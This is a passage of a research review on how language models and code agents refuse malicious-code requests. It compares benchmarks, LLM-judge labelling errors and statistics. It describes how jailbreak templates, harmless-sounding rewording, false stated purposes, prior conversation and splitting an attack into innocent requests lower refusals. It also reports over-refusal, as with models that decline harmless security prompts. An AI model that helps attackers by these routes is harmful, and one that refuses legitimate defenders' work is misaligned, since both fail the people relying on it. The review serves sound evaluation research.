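*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that, on 2,000 harmful requests, reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 30.9% to 41.5% in Qwen3-32B. *SafeRBench* (2025), which used different requests, found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the middle-sized ones safer. The same family of models can apparently give opposite results depending on the prompts and the scoring.

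Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) also measured false refusals in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They sent about 2,500 harmful and 2,900 harmless prompts to four open models, 32 times in each mode, and recorded whether each model usually refused. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same outcome in both modes. Where the outcome changed, three models answered more of both kinds of prompt, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. None got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in the way the second hypothesis predicts.

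Much of the decision about whether to refuse seems to happen early. Ri and colleagues used a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether it would refuse, with a balanced accuracy between 76% and 88%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the written reasoning influences the outcome, so the decision isn't complete before the reasoning begins. Both findings could hold if the opening sentences of the reasoning matter most.

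### Do specialised code models refuse less?

Another way to test the two hypotheses is to compare a code model with a general-purpose model from the same family. The comparison is only fair if both models had the same safety training, and developers rarely publish enough to show this. *Code as a Weapon* argues that code models ought to refuse more than general ones, because their answers can be ready-to-run weapons, but concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether they do.

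The available comparisons are weak. In *MalwareBench*, from *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), Qwen-Coder-Turbo refused 58.81% of requests and Qwen-Max refused 63.20%, but these 2024 models probably differ in much more than their coding data. *MOCHA* (2025) suggests that larger Qwen2.5-Coder models reject more malicious prompts than smaller ones, which favours the second hypothesis, though size affects far more than coding. Specialising in code doesn't guarantee greater skill at security work either, since the general-purpose DeepSeek R1 consistently beat DeepSeek Coder-V2 in *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026).

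The way developers specialise a model may affect its refusals more than the subject they specialise it in. *SafeCOMM* (2025) looked at models that had gone through continued pre-training, which is further training on a large amount of new text, in this case about telecommunications. Without safety training afterwards, these models gave harmful answers to more than 70% of the requests in one general test. A code model could lose its refusals in the same way after continued pre-training on source code if its developers don't repeat the safety training.

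There is little evidence that coding skill itself weakens refusals. Training that neglects safety does weaken them, but a few hundred safety examples can prevent much of the loss. There is also little evidence that more capable models are better at recognizing harmful requests, since reasoning mode mostly left refusal rates unchanged or moved them in the same direction for harmful and harmless requests. The first hypothesis could still hold for effective assistance, which can increase with coding skill even if the refusal rate stays the same.

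### Why closed models are harder to judge

Developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't publish how much coding and safety training they use, or in what order. The forgetting seen in open models might occur if a long period of coding training comes last, but may never occur if developers mix the two throughout. Outsiders have fine-tuned some closed models through OpenAI's service, but the effects of this small amount of extra training don't show how the original coding training affected the models' refusals.

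Comparing an older release with a newer one doesn't solve the problem, because the developer may have changed the model's size, safety data and classifiers along with its coding ability. Even comparing Grok with reasoning on and off may not isolate the effect of reasoning, because xAI may have given each mode different safety training. If so, the drop in successful attacks may be due as much to that training as to the reasoning.

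A developer could run the missing experiment by training two copies of a model with the same safety examples but different amounts of coding practice, then sending both copies the same malicious code requests and legitimate security requests.

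## Benchmarks that count refusals of malicious-code requests

Most published refusal rates for code models come from benchmarks. Researchers collect a fixed set of malicious requests, send them to each model, label every response as a refusal or something else, and report the share of refusals. The choice of requests and the choice of labeller can each change that share by more than 20 percentage points.

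### CyberSecEval and the false refusal rate

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the earliest of these benchmarks, built at Meta. Security professionals wrote three kinds of sentence fragments: an opening such as "As a security analyst", a form of request, and an attack technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. The researchers joined the fragments into sentences and had a Llama chat model rewrite them to add variety. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten attack categories.

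Seven Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT models each responded to every prompt three times. A program searched each response for signs of a refusal. If it found none, a Llama model described what the response could mean for an attack, and a Code Llama model judged whether the response would help the attacker. On average, the models gave helpful responses to 52% of the requests (53% in the paper's introduction).

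Answers that were no use to an attacker counted as safe, so this compliance rate can be lower than 100% minus the refusal rate. This affects how to interpret one of the main findings, that the Code Llama models complied more often than the general-purpose Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that the Code Llama models were better at writing the code and might also have had less safety training. If the models differed only in skill, Code Llama could have refused as often as Llama 2 and still had a higher compliance rate.

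The models were least likely to help with hiding on a compromised machine or running an attacker's code on it. They were most likely to help with finding machines on a network or gathering information about them. The last two tasks are dual-use, so some of this compliance may have been the right response.

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this problem by adding harmless prompts that sound malicious. It plotted each model's success at declining attack requests against its false refusal rate, the share of these harmless prompts that the model refused.

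CodeLlama-70B declined attack requests much more often than the other Code Llama models and nearly as often as the best models in the test. But it also refused 70% of the harmless prompts, while several other models refused fewer than 15%. Tested on only the 2023 prompts, CodeLlama-70B would have looked like a clear improvement.

Average compliance with the attack requests had fallen to 28% by spring 2024, but the models tested were a newer group that included Llama 3, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The 2024 benchmark also had small exploit-writing puzzles. Most models scored zero on the puzzles that involved SQL injection, a common way to attack databases, and GPT-4 scored 20%. The responses that a judge labelled helpful to an attacker therefore usually came from models that couldn't exploit a simple test program.

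These prompts are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. In the *PurpCode* tests, even the 14-billion-parameter starting model responded safely to more than 99% of the attack requests, about as many as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Better safety training in general may explain this, but the prompts have been public since 2023, so developers may also have trained on them or on close copies.

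### RMCBench: requests in words and requests in code

For *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected 392 repositories of malicious code from the code-sharing site GitHub and had GPT-3.5 summarise what the programs did. They checked the summaries by hand, then used them to write requests for new code. In other prompts, they included part or all of a malicious program and asked the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. They sent all 473 prompts to 11 models.

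| Kind of request | Prompts | Average refusal rate | GPT-4's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description with openly malicious words | 80 | 60.80% | 75.00% |
| Description without such words | 102 | 28.43% | 35.29% |
| Description inside a jailbreak template | 100 | 36.18% | 56.00% |
| Completing a malicious program | 100 | 15.36% | 13.00% |
| Translating a malicious program | 91 | 7.29% | 4.40% |
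| All requests | 473 | 28.71% | 35.73% |

On average, the models refused 40.36% of the requests written in words and 11.52% of those that contained code. The overall rate was 28.71% because there were 282 prompts of the first kind and 191 of the second; weighting the two kinds equally would have given 25.94%. If the researchers had used only the openly malicious descriptions, they would have reported that models refuse most requests.

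Refusals were less than half as common when a description avoided words such as "virus" and "attack". But the first two rows of the table describe different programs, so wording may not account for the whole difference. Six of the 11 models refused requests inside a jailbreak template more often than requests without one, perhaps because the template itself looked suspicious.

The low refusal rates for code show a fault in the models' safety training, because a model that answers has failed to react to obviously malicious code. But it has given the requester much less help than a model that writes a whole program from a description. Someone who asks for a translation already has the whole malicious program. In most of the completion prompts, the researchers had removed only a small section, 3.8 lines on average, and added a comment describing the missing code.

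Chen and colleagues also concluded that models refuse less often as the input gets longer. Their evidence is a table of percentages for different input lengths, but each row adds up to 100%, so the percentages seem to show how the refusals were distributed across lengths. The conclusion requires the refusal rate at each length, because if most of the prompts were short, most of the refusals would be for short prompts even if length had no effect.

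Code models did not consistently refuse more or less often than general ones. CodeLlama-13B refused 30.66% of all requests, compared with 48.84% for Llama-2-13B, the general model of the same size and family. But DeepSeek-Coder-7B, also a code model, refused 44.19%, the second-highest rate of the 11 models and well above GPT-4's.

### MalwareBench: 29 models and a score for quality

*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* introduced MalwareBench with 320 requests that experts wrote by hand. The requests cover six types of malicious purpose, including stealing information and making a service unavailable. The team also rewrote each request with 11 known jailbreak methods, which produced 3,520 more prompts, and sent these to 29 models. The published results for the plain requests cover 12 of those models.

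LLM judges first decided whether each response was a refusal, and gave refusals a 0. They scored the rest from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (a full explanation with well-developed code). The average quality of a model's answers, shown here for seven of the models, is its average score divided by the share of requests it answered.

| Model | Plain requests refused | Average quality of answers to plain requests | Rewritten requests refused |
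|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B | 89.69% | 3.8 | 76.86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.25% | 3.7 | 61.25% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 70.31% | 3.9 | 77.29% |
| CodeGen 350M | 65.63% | 1.5 | 54.57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.38% | 3.9 | 33.54% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 54.38% | 3.6 | 48.37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.31% | 4.0 | 39.96% |

CodeGen, a very small code model, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models of its time, had similar refusal rates on the plain requests. CodeGen's answers were mostly irrelevant or vague, while nearly all of o1-preview's included what looked like complete code. The judges read the code without running it, so even a score of 4 doesn't mean a program worked. The paper also reports that models with higher refusal rates have lower average scores, but this is largely because the scoring counts every refusal as 0.

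According to the abstract, the jailbreak methods reduced the average refusal rate from 60.93% to 39.92%. The paper's tables show a smaller drop, from 61% to 53% on average for the 12 models with results on both sets. Two of the models in the table above refused more of the rewritten requests than of the plain ones.

The ten closed models refused 57% of the rewritten requests on average, and the 19 open ones refused 46%. The five code models refused 71% of the plain requests and the seven general ones 54%, whereas CyberSecEval found in 2023 that code models refused less often than general ones. DeepSeek's 236-billion-parameter code model also refused more of the rewritten requests than its general model of the same size, 53.64% against 43.35%. How developers train a model seems to matter more than whether they sell it as a code model.

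The effect of size was also inconsistent. CodeLlama refused more of the rewritten requests at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but Qwen2.5-Coder refused fewer at 32 billion (38.41%) than at 7 billion (49.73%). *MOCHA* found the opposite for smaller models in the same Qwen family. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested 70 models on 509 harmful programming requests and found that larger models were less likely to give harmful answers, and that code models did no better than general-purpose ones. However, only 155 of their prompts concern malware, and the rest cover matters such as copyright and biased code.

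On average, the 12 models refused 67% of the requests that described particular features or vulnerabilities, but 47% of the vaguer ones. A detailed request may give a model more evidence of bad intent.

### Labels for what a model says and what it delivers

Nearly all of these models are now obsolete. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, from August 2026, reports results for 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 harmful requests of 14 kinds. The requests didn't focus on code. The models refused in 77% of cases and complied fully or partly in 21%, and a safety filter blocked the exchange in the other 2%. Compliance ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. Llama 3.1 8B is among the older models in the study, so newer models evidently don't always refuse more.

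The study's main contribution is a taxonomy of refusals, which shows how easily simple labelling can fail. The simplest method, searching responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", counts a model as refusing even if it apologises and then writes the program. It also counts a model as answering if it declines in unexpected words.

The second error has become much more likely. In early 2024, more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models included an apology or an expression of regret. By early 2026, the figure was between 0% and 4%. A script that counts only apologies would have worked fairly well on the older models but would miss nearly every refusal by the newer ones. Across all 16 models, about 90% of refusals still contained an explicit statement that the model wouldn't do what the user wanted, and in the rest the user had to infer it. A longer list of phrases would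 therefore find many of the refusals.

To avoid this problem, the taxonomy sorts responses by whether they deliver all, part or none of what the user requested, regardless of what the model says it is doing. An apology followed by the full program counts as compliance, while a harmless response counts as a refusal even if it opens with "certainly". Two people using these rules agreed on all 100 responses in a test set, and GPT-5.5, as an LLM judge, matched the final human labels on 95 of them.

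GPT-5.5 was less reliable at identifying refusals that came with substantial alternative help, matching the human labels 83% of the time. Such help appeared in 39% of refusals. It is usually safer than what the user wanted, but a security benchmark would need to check whether an attacker could use it. The judge refused to label about 0.5% of responses.

Researchers also have to decide how to label mixed responses. Al-Kaswan and colleagues use four labels: a plain refusal, a refusal with harmless information, an answer with a warning, and a plain answer. The researchers treat an answer with a warning as harmful, which makes sense for code because the warning doesn't stop the program from running. In RMCBench, a response that rejects the malicious part and supplies only harmless code counts as a refusal.

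Even with clear categories, LLM judges can label the same responses very differently. MalwareBench used three judges to label models' responses to the same rewritten requests. The models' average refusal rate was 45% based on GPT-4o's labels, 63% based on GPT-4o-mini's and 41% based on Llama 3.3's. The paper's overall refusal rate of 49.65% is the average of the three.

Three experts had labelled 300 responses by hand, and their labels show where the judges went wrong. GPT-4o-mini mistook an answer for a refusal in about 25% of these responses and a refusal for an answer in about 1%. GPT-4o was much more accurate, and Llama 3.3 tended to miss refusals. If the judges made errors at the same rates on all the other responses, correcting for them would give average refusal rates of 41% for GPT-4o, 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama 3.3. Most of the disagreement between the judges would disappear,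 and the overall rate of 49.65% would be too high.

CyberSecEval's compliance rate was probably too low. The researchers checked 465 responses from the 2023 test by hand and found a precision of 94%, meaning that 94% of the responses labelled helpful to an attacker really were. The recall was 84%, so the method found 84% of the truly helpful responses and missed the rest. A better estimate of the compliance rate is

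52% × 0.94 / 0.84 ≈ 58%

provided that the checked responses were typical.

RMCBench used GPT-4 to judge responses, and Chen and colleagues report that it was 96.2% accurate on a sample of 269, but by their own counts it labelled 237 correctly, which is 88%. The errors barely affect the refusal rate, since GPT-4 found 65 refusals and the human labellers found 60. They affect the count of harmful answers more, because 27 of the 195 responses that GPT-4 labelled harmful were actually unclear, and some of these contained only fragments of malicious code. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% therefore overestimates how often models gave harmful help.

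### Why rates from different benchmarks don't match

None of the thirteen prompt collections that Young and Moody reviewed in May 2026, which include the ones above, reports a statistic such as Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. Kappa measures how much labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each label 90% of responses as refusals. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would still agree on 82% of responses (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which means their agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect.

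CyberSecEval, RMCBench and MalwareBench all included hand checks of their automatic labels, so the review is wrong to say that none of the collections has a human baseline for checking LLM judges. But the three don't report how often their human labellers disagreed with each other, which kappa would show. Reporting it needn't be difficult. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, which isn't one of the thirteen, reports a kappa of 1.0 between its two human labellers on whether a model complied, and 0.857 between GPT-5.5 and the final human labels.

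The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, but size is a poor guide to how informative a collection is. The largest, CySecBench, consists of prompts that language models generated from 657 malicious terms. MalwareBench's 3,520 prompts are rewritten versions of only 320 requests. JailbreakBench, the smallest, has 100 prompts. About ten of them concern malware or hacking, so one changed answer moves the refusal rate for those by about 10 percentage points. For 320 independent requests and a refusal rate of 61%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way.

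A bigger problem is that the benchmarks measure different things. OpenAI's o4-mini responded safely to nearly all the CyberSecEval attack requests but refused only 7.1% of the requests in CIRCLE, another 2025 benchmark. CIRCLE's 1,260 prompts ask a model to run code that uses up a computer's processor, memory or disk space, and some of them sound like ordinary work. Both results can be right because the two benchmarks contain very different kinds of request.

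One of the thirteen collections, Scam2Prompt, contains 1,559 innocent requests of the kind a developer would make. The harm occurs when the model's code includes a link to a scam website, so a good model would write the code without the link rather than refuse. The tested models included such a link for between 12.7% and 43.8% of the prompts.

Reusing old prompts makes comparisons somewhat easier. The plain text prompts in JAWS-Bench are the 182 RMCBench descriptions without a jailbreak template. Code agents accepted 61% of them in 2025, so they refused at most 39%, while the 11 models in the 2024 study had refused about 43%. The improvement on CyberSecEval hadn't carried over to these requests, at least for agents, though the models and judges had also changed.

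### Comparing models on the same benchmark

Many of these problems shrink when researchers send the same prompts to two models, or to one model before and after a change in training, and label the responses in the same way. A large difference in refusal rates is then good evidence that the models treat those requests differently. The difference may not come from training, however, because a safety classifier may account for some of a closed model's refusals.

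Even with the same judge, a comparison can be unfair, because the judge may make more mistakes with some models than with others. In MalwareBench, all three judges gave o1-preview a refusal rate between 76% and 79%. For CodeGen 350M, the rate was 81% according to GPT-4o-mini but 40% according to Llama 3.3, possibly because GPT-4o-mini counted irrelevant output as a refusal. CodeGen's refusal rate is therefore slightly higher than o1-preview's according to one judge and about half as high according to another. A hand check that pools responses from all the models can hide this kind of error, so researchers would need to check a sample from each model.

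A low refusal rate is stronger evidence than a high one. If a model writes malware in response to a plain request, and a person confirms that the response was labeled correctly, its refusal training has failed on that request. A 99% refusal rate shows only that the model declines requests with those particular wordings. Ten of the thirteen collections test each request with a single message, so they don't cover users who try again after a refusal.

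## Paired requests: the same task asked in different ways

Paired requests are two versions of one task that differ in a single feature, such as the stated purpose. Researchers send both versions to the same model and compare the responses to isolate the effect of that feature. RMCBench couldn't isolate the effect of malicious wording because its openly malicious prompts and its neutral ones described different programs.

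Only pairs with different outcomes affect the result. If a model answers only the first version in 30 of 100 pairs and only the second in 10, the feature changes the answer rate by 20 percentage points. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same words, so a single pair is weak evidence. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent identical security requests several times, and two responses to the same request differed in outcome between about 5% and 13% of the time.

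### Asking for code or for an explanation

One way to vary a request is to change the form of answer it asks for. A code request might ask for a working keylogger, and the matching knowledge request would ask how keyloggers work. Young and Moody set out to sort existing malicious prompts into these two kinds.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* used five language models to label 3,133 prompts from four public collections. The models received the same definitions and eight worked examples, and a label needed three of the five votes. *Code as a Weapon* extended this work in May 2026 to 6,675 prompts from eight collections, with a new panel of judges. The panel labeled 4,748 prompts as code requests and 1,923 as knowledge requests, and reached no majority on the other four. All five judges agreed on 77% of the prompts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.767, meaning they agreed far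 more often than by chance.

The two panels gave the same label to 94% of the 3,133 prompts they shared. Young and Moody consider this their main result and stress that the panels had no judge in common, but their own lists include Qwen3-Coder-Next on both panels, and GLM-5.1 on the second panel is a newer version of GLM-5 on the first. The agreement is still good evidence that others could reproduce the labels, though it is less surprising than it may seem because the judges only had to classify each prompt as a request for software or for text. Nobody has checked the labels against human ones.

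The labels help explain why refusal rates from different benchmarks disagree, because the benchmarks contain different mixes of requests. All 473 RMCBench prompts are code requests, while about three quarters of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a general collection of harmful requests from 2023, are knowledge requests.

A code label doesn't mean a model should refuse the request, though. Of the 4,748 code requests, 971 come from Scam2Prompt, whose prompts are innocent requests from developers. A model that answered all 971 with safe code and refused the rest would refuse only 80% of the code requests.

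The main evidence on whether models treat knowledge requests and code requests differently is Young and Moody's benchmark of thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all the knowledge requests, but their refusal rates for code requests were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower, so the model with the largest gap refused only about 28% of code requests.

In May 2026, Young and Moody described this study as unpublished, and it doesn't appear to have been published since. Without the paper, other researchers can't see how each model scored or how the responses were labelled.

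The comparison may also be less well matched than it sounds. The 388 knowledge requests prepared for the study all come from AdvBench, which covers fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware. Only 129 of the 1,554 code requests come from AdvBench, and these aren't coding versions of the same 388 tasks. A model might refuse a question about weapons more readily than a request for a network tool because of the subject, so the gap can't be attributed to the form of the answer alone.

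RedCode, a 2024 benchmark for code agents, has closer pairs, though they vary the form of the request, not the answer. It describes each risky action once in ordinary language and once in code. According to Young and Moody's review, agents rejected the ordinary-language versions less often. RMCBench found the opposite, with far fewer refusals when a prompt contained code, but its code prompts and text prompts involved different tasks. These results don't establish that code always gets past refusal training more easily than prose.

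### Changing the stated purpose

Linder and colleagues give an example in which different preambles introduce a request for the same actions. The request asks a model to search an organisation's cloud storage for files that probably hold passwords, download them and clear the access logs. Three leading models refused it with one preamble and complied with another. A preamble can therefore decide the outcome, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

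CIRCLE, the benchmark about using up a computer's resources, provides more systematic evidence, with each task worded both as an openly malicious request and as a plausibly harmless one. Young and Moody report that the harmless-sounding versions led to substantially fewer refusals across the seven commercial models they tested.

It is reasonable for a model to refuse someone who announces a malicious purpose. The request that got help is the worrying one, because attackers don't have to state their purpose. Linder and colleagues therefore want developers to base refusals on the technical content of a request. They asked security experts to ignore the stated purpose and rate requests on five dimensions.

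| Dimension | What the experts rate | Rating of the cloud-storage request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the response would demonstrate | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve security | Limited |
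| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders would make such a request | Low |

A developer then turns the ratings into a policy. The strictest of the three sample policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The cloud-storage request fails the risk test with either preamble, so a model following this policy would refuse both versions.

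This kind of consistency can hurt legitimate users. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a way to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attacker behaviour put both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as less risky and less technically demanding, and as quite common among legitimate users, which seems right. But they rated the defensive benefit of both as negligible, so the strictest policy would refuse both. The other two sample policies use all five ratings and can make finer distinctions.

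The ratings are partly a matter of opinion. Experts disagreed about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database, and Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective. They present the framework as a summary of expert judgement, not an objective measurement. A developer would also need software to produce the ratings automatically, which Linder and colleagues leave to later work.

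Attacks split into harmless-looking requests are a more serious problem for the framework. It partly addresses them by having experts rate each request by the most it could contribute to any of the attacks it might support. This should catch a request for an exploit, which contributes much to any attack that uses it. But if an attacker splits a program for stealing files into ten requests of equal size, each contributes only a tenth of the attack even in the worst case, so a policy that allows small contributions would allow all ten. A developer could refuse anything that contributes a tenth of a possible attack, but the model would then refuse a lot of ordinary programming.

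Linder and colleagues expect that adding up contributions over a whole conversation would detect more attacks split across messages, though not all of them.

Neither the preamble nor the technical content can show whether a system's owner has given permission, but an agent can sometimes look for evidence before it acts. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Fredrikson and Kolter, 2026) scores agents on whether they refuse and on whether they gather context before deciding. Nine of its tests tell the agent to probe a feature of a real public website, such as an airport's parking page or a power company's outage map. The researchers never allow the agent to attack the site, but they count a detailed plan for finding the site's weaknesses as a risk, since a person or a less cautious model could carry it out.

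### Changing what came before

Yang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed the conversation before it. Their benchmark, 3R-Bench, has 150 real questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. Three experts chose 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk questions. The high-risk questions sought help that could directly enable harm, such as a break-in or malware. Eight models answered the questions, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

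The benchmark sorts responses into four categories: refusals, partial help, full help, and blocks by the provider's own safeguards. A response counts as full help if it supplies what the user asked for, even with warnings. Nobody ran the code or followed the instructions, so the label doesn't show whether the help works. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the responses, including its own. Experts reviewed 200 of the labels and, after discussion, confirmed them all.

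On a sample of 25 high-risk questions asked without any earlier conversation, the models gave full help in 102 of 200 cases.

For the ambiguous questions, the researchers then invented a short conversation history in which the assistant had already refused or answered the same question twice. The table combines the models' own refusals with the providers' blocks.

| History before the question | Refused or blocked | Partial help | Full help |
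|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 19.0% | 75.3% |
| Two invented refusals | 10.3% | 32.0% | 57.8% |
| Two invented answers | 4.8% | 14.3% | 81.0% |

After the invented refusals, full help fell by 17.5 percentage points, but refusals and blocks rose by only 4.5. Most of the lost full help became partial help, so a benchmark that counted only refusals would have missed about three quarters of the effect.

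The effect of earlier refusals looks reliable, since it recurred in a smaller repeat with five models and three responses per question. Full help was much less common after refusals (74.3%) than with no history (93.0%). The small increase after invented answers didn't recur, with full help at 90.0%. Earlier refusals hardly affected responses to clearly benign questions, which got full help in 397 of 400 cases.

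Earlier turns in a conversation can affect whether a model helps, even when they concern a different task. On 20 of the ambiguous questions, models gave full help 41.9% of the time after the assistant had refused the same question, 76.9% after it had answered that question, and 67.5% after it had answered an unrelated request about resetting a password. Models may be continuing a pattern of cooperation or refusal as well as judging the current question.

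If one refusal makes the next more likely, asking again in the same conversation will succeed less often than calculated earlier for independent attempts. A defender who is wrongly refused once could also lose later answers. However, the conversation histories were invented, and a model's own refusal might have a different effect.

### Working towards a request step by step

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues led up to the final request gradually. The conversation contained the original question, an explanation, a discussion of feasibility and a limited proof of concept (a small demonstration that an attack can work) before the user asked for another proof of concept. Across 75 questions of all three kinds, full help fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, although one might expect the gradual approach to wear down a model's caution.

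| Model | Full help when asked directly (of 75) | Full help after the conversation (of 75) | Direct questions blocked by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 37 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 20 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 46 | 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 57 | 51 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 46 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71 | 69 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 46 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 59 | 19 |

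The falls in three models add up to more than the net fall across all models. Only Terra and Sol gave more help after the conversation, and they were also the only models whose provider, OpenAI, had blocked any of the direct questions. OpenAI blocked 29 of these questions but none of the longer conversations. Fourteen of the 29 got full help after the conversation, accounting for most of the two models' combined gain of 22. The increase therefore seems to be due more to what OpenAI's safeguards blocked than to a change in what the models were willing to answer.

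The fall in the other models is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra context may help some models assess everything the user is asking for. Among responses that changed from full help to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed at full help. But full help for benign questions also fell, from 199 to 180 out of 200, so better detection of harmful intent doesn't fully explain the change.

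The last message in the conversation also asked for a demonstration, whereas people on a question-and-answer site often want an explanation. Some models may be more reluctant to write attack code than to discuss the attack. That would be the opposite of Young and Moody's result, though they tested specialised coding models and used different requests.

The original question stayed visible in the experiment, so the result also doesn't show that splitting up an attack is ineffective. MOCHA spreads a malicious goal over requests that look innocent, and Young and Moody report that this lowered one model's refusal rate by up to 54.1 percentage points. The two results are compatible if models become more cautious when the goal is visible and less cautious when it is hidden.

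### When the user explains

A legitimate user who gets a refusal may explain what the request is for. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by giving 398 harmful-looking requests a harmless purpose each and simulating 5,970 conversations with 14 models. The requests covered many kinds of harm and weren't specific to cybersecurity, so the effect sizes may not carry over to code.

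For each request, the researchers made a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information that the user needed. They measured help as the share of the checklist that a model supplied. A separate judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and scores of 4 or more counted as harmful.

On the bare request, models supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist. When the request included its harmless purpose, they supplied about 25% to 72%, so they had been withholding information they could provide. In longer conversations where the user clarified the purpose at least once, they supplied 37.0% to 75.2%.

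Thirteen of the 14 models supplied more information in these conversations than in a single response to a request that included the purpose. Zheng and colleagues conclude that gradual clarification can work better than explaining everything at the start. This comparison favours the conversations because it counts the information from several responses against the information from one. A fairer comparison is with conversations that had the same number of turns but no clarification. GPT-5.4 supplied 65.4% of the checklist with clarification and 42.8% without it, and every other model also supplied more with it.

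Models seem more likely to relax a refusal when the user gives a reason than when the user adds nothing new. When users explained their purpose, responses covered 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than a model's average response. When users only objected to the refusal, coverage was 7.1 points below average, with no reduction in harm. Similarly, in 3R-Bench, full help was less common when the user repeated a refused question without new information.

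Clarification also made responses more harmful. The average harm score rose from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next 80B. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, which takes the worst response in each conversation, so a score can't fall as the conversation gets longer. Without clarification, the scores still rose to 1.7 and 3.3, so most of Qwen3-Next's increase occurred even when the user explained nothing.

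Conversations that began with an outright refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with substantial help, with average scores between 3.0 and 3.3 when users clarified. The first response, which is all that most refusal benchmarks record, was a poor predictor of how safe the whole conversation would be.

Every user in the simulation had a harmless purpose, so the study can't show how often the same models would help someone who lied about theirs. An attacker can give the same explanation as a defender, and a model that helps after an honest clarification may be just as likely to help after a false one.

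## Tests of code agents that can run what they write

In most of the tests so far, nobody ran the code the models wrote. Researchers who test a code agent can let it act and then check what changed. They usually put the agent in a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system, with fake passwords, disposable files and local servers that the agent can safely damage. When the agent stops, a script checks for the harmful effect, such as a missing system file.

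These effects are better evidence than the agent's words, and sometimes better than a list of its commands. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a software package that secretly sends out the developer's passwords. The session record may show only an ordinary install command and a success message, while the receiving server's log shows that the passwords arrived. An LLM judge reading the session record could easily miss the theft.

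### RedCode: running risky code and writing malware

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind. One part has 4,050 requests to carry out a risky operation. The researchers chose 25 scenarios, such as deleting a system file or reading a list of user accounts, and prepared 30 Python programs for each. They translated the programs for 20 scenarios into Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system. Then they described every program in words, once briefly and once step by step.

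A script recorded whether the agent rejected each request, tried and failed, or achieved the risky effect. The agents most often rejected operations on the operating system and its files. They were much less likely to reject code with a subtle flaw, such as a badly seeded random number generator.

Guo and colleagues consider the second result a serious safety concern, but it is weaker evidence of a failed safeguard. Programmers run flawed code every day, and running it once in a container usually does no damage. An average over all 25 scenarios therefore mixes requests an agent clearly should refuse with some it could reasonably carry out.

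The other part has 160 prompts for malware, 20 in each of eight categories. Each prompt gives the first line of a Python function and a comment describing the malicious things the function should do. GPT-4 judged whether the finished code included everything in the comment.

The researchers concluded that models that are better at coding write more effective malware. They report a correlation of 0.448 between success on these prompts and scores on HumanEval, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With only nine models, this correlation could easily be due to chance. The success measure also counts refusals as failures, so Claude Opus, which refused 98.9% of the prompts, scores low however well it codes.

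Counting only the prompts each model answered gives somewhat clearer support. GPT-4o succeeded on about 86% of these, GPT-4 on 75%, Mistral-7B on 60% and Llama-2-7B on 44%. DeepSeek-Coder, a specialised code model, succeeded on only 56%.

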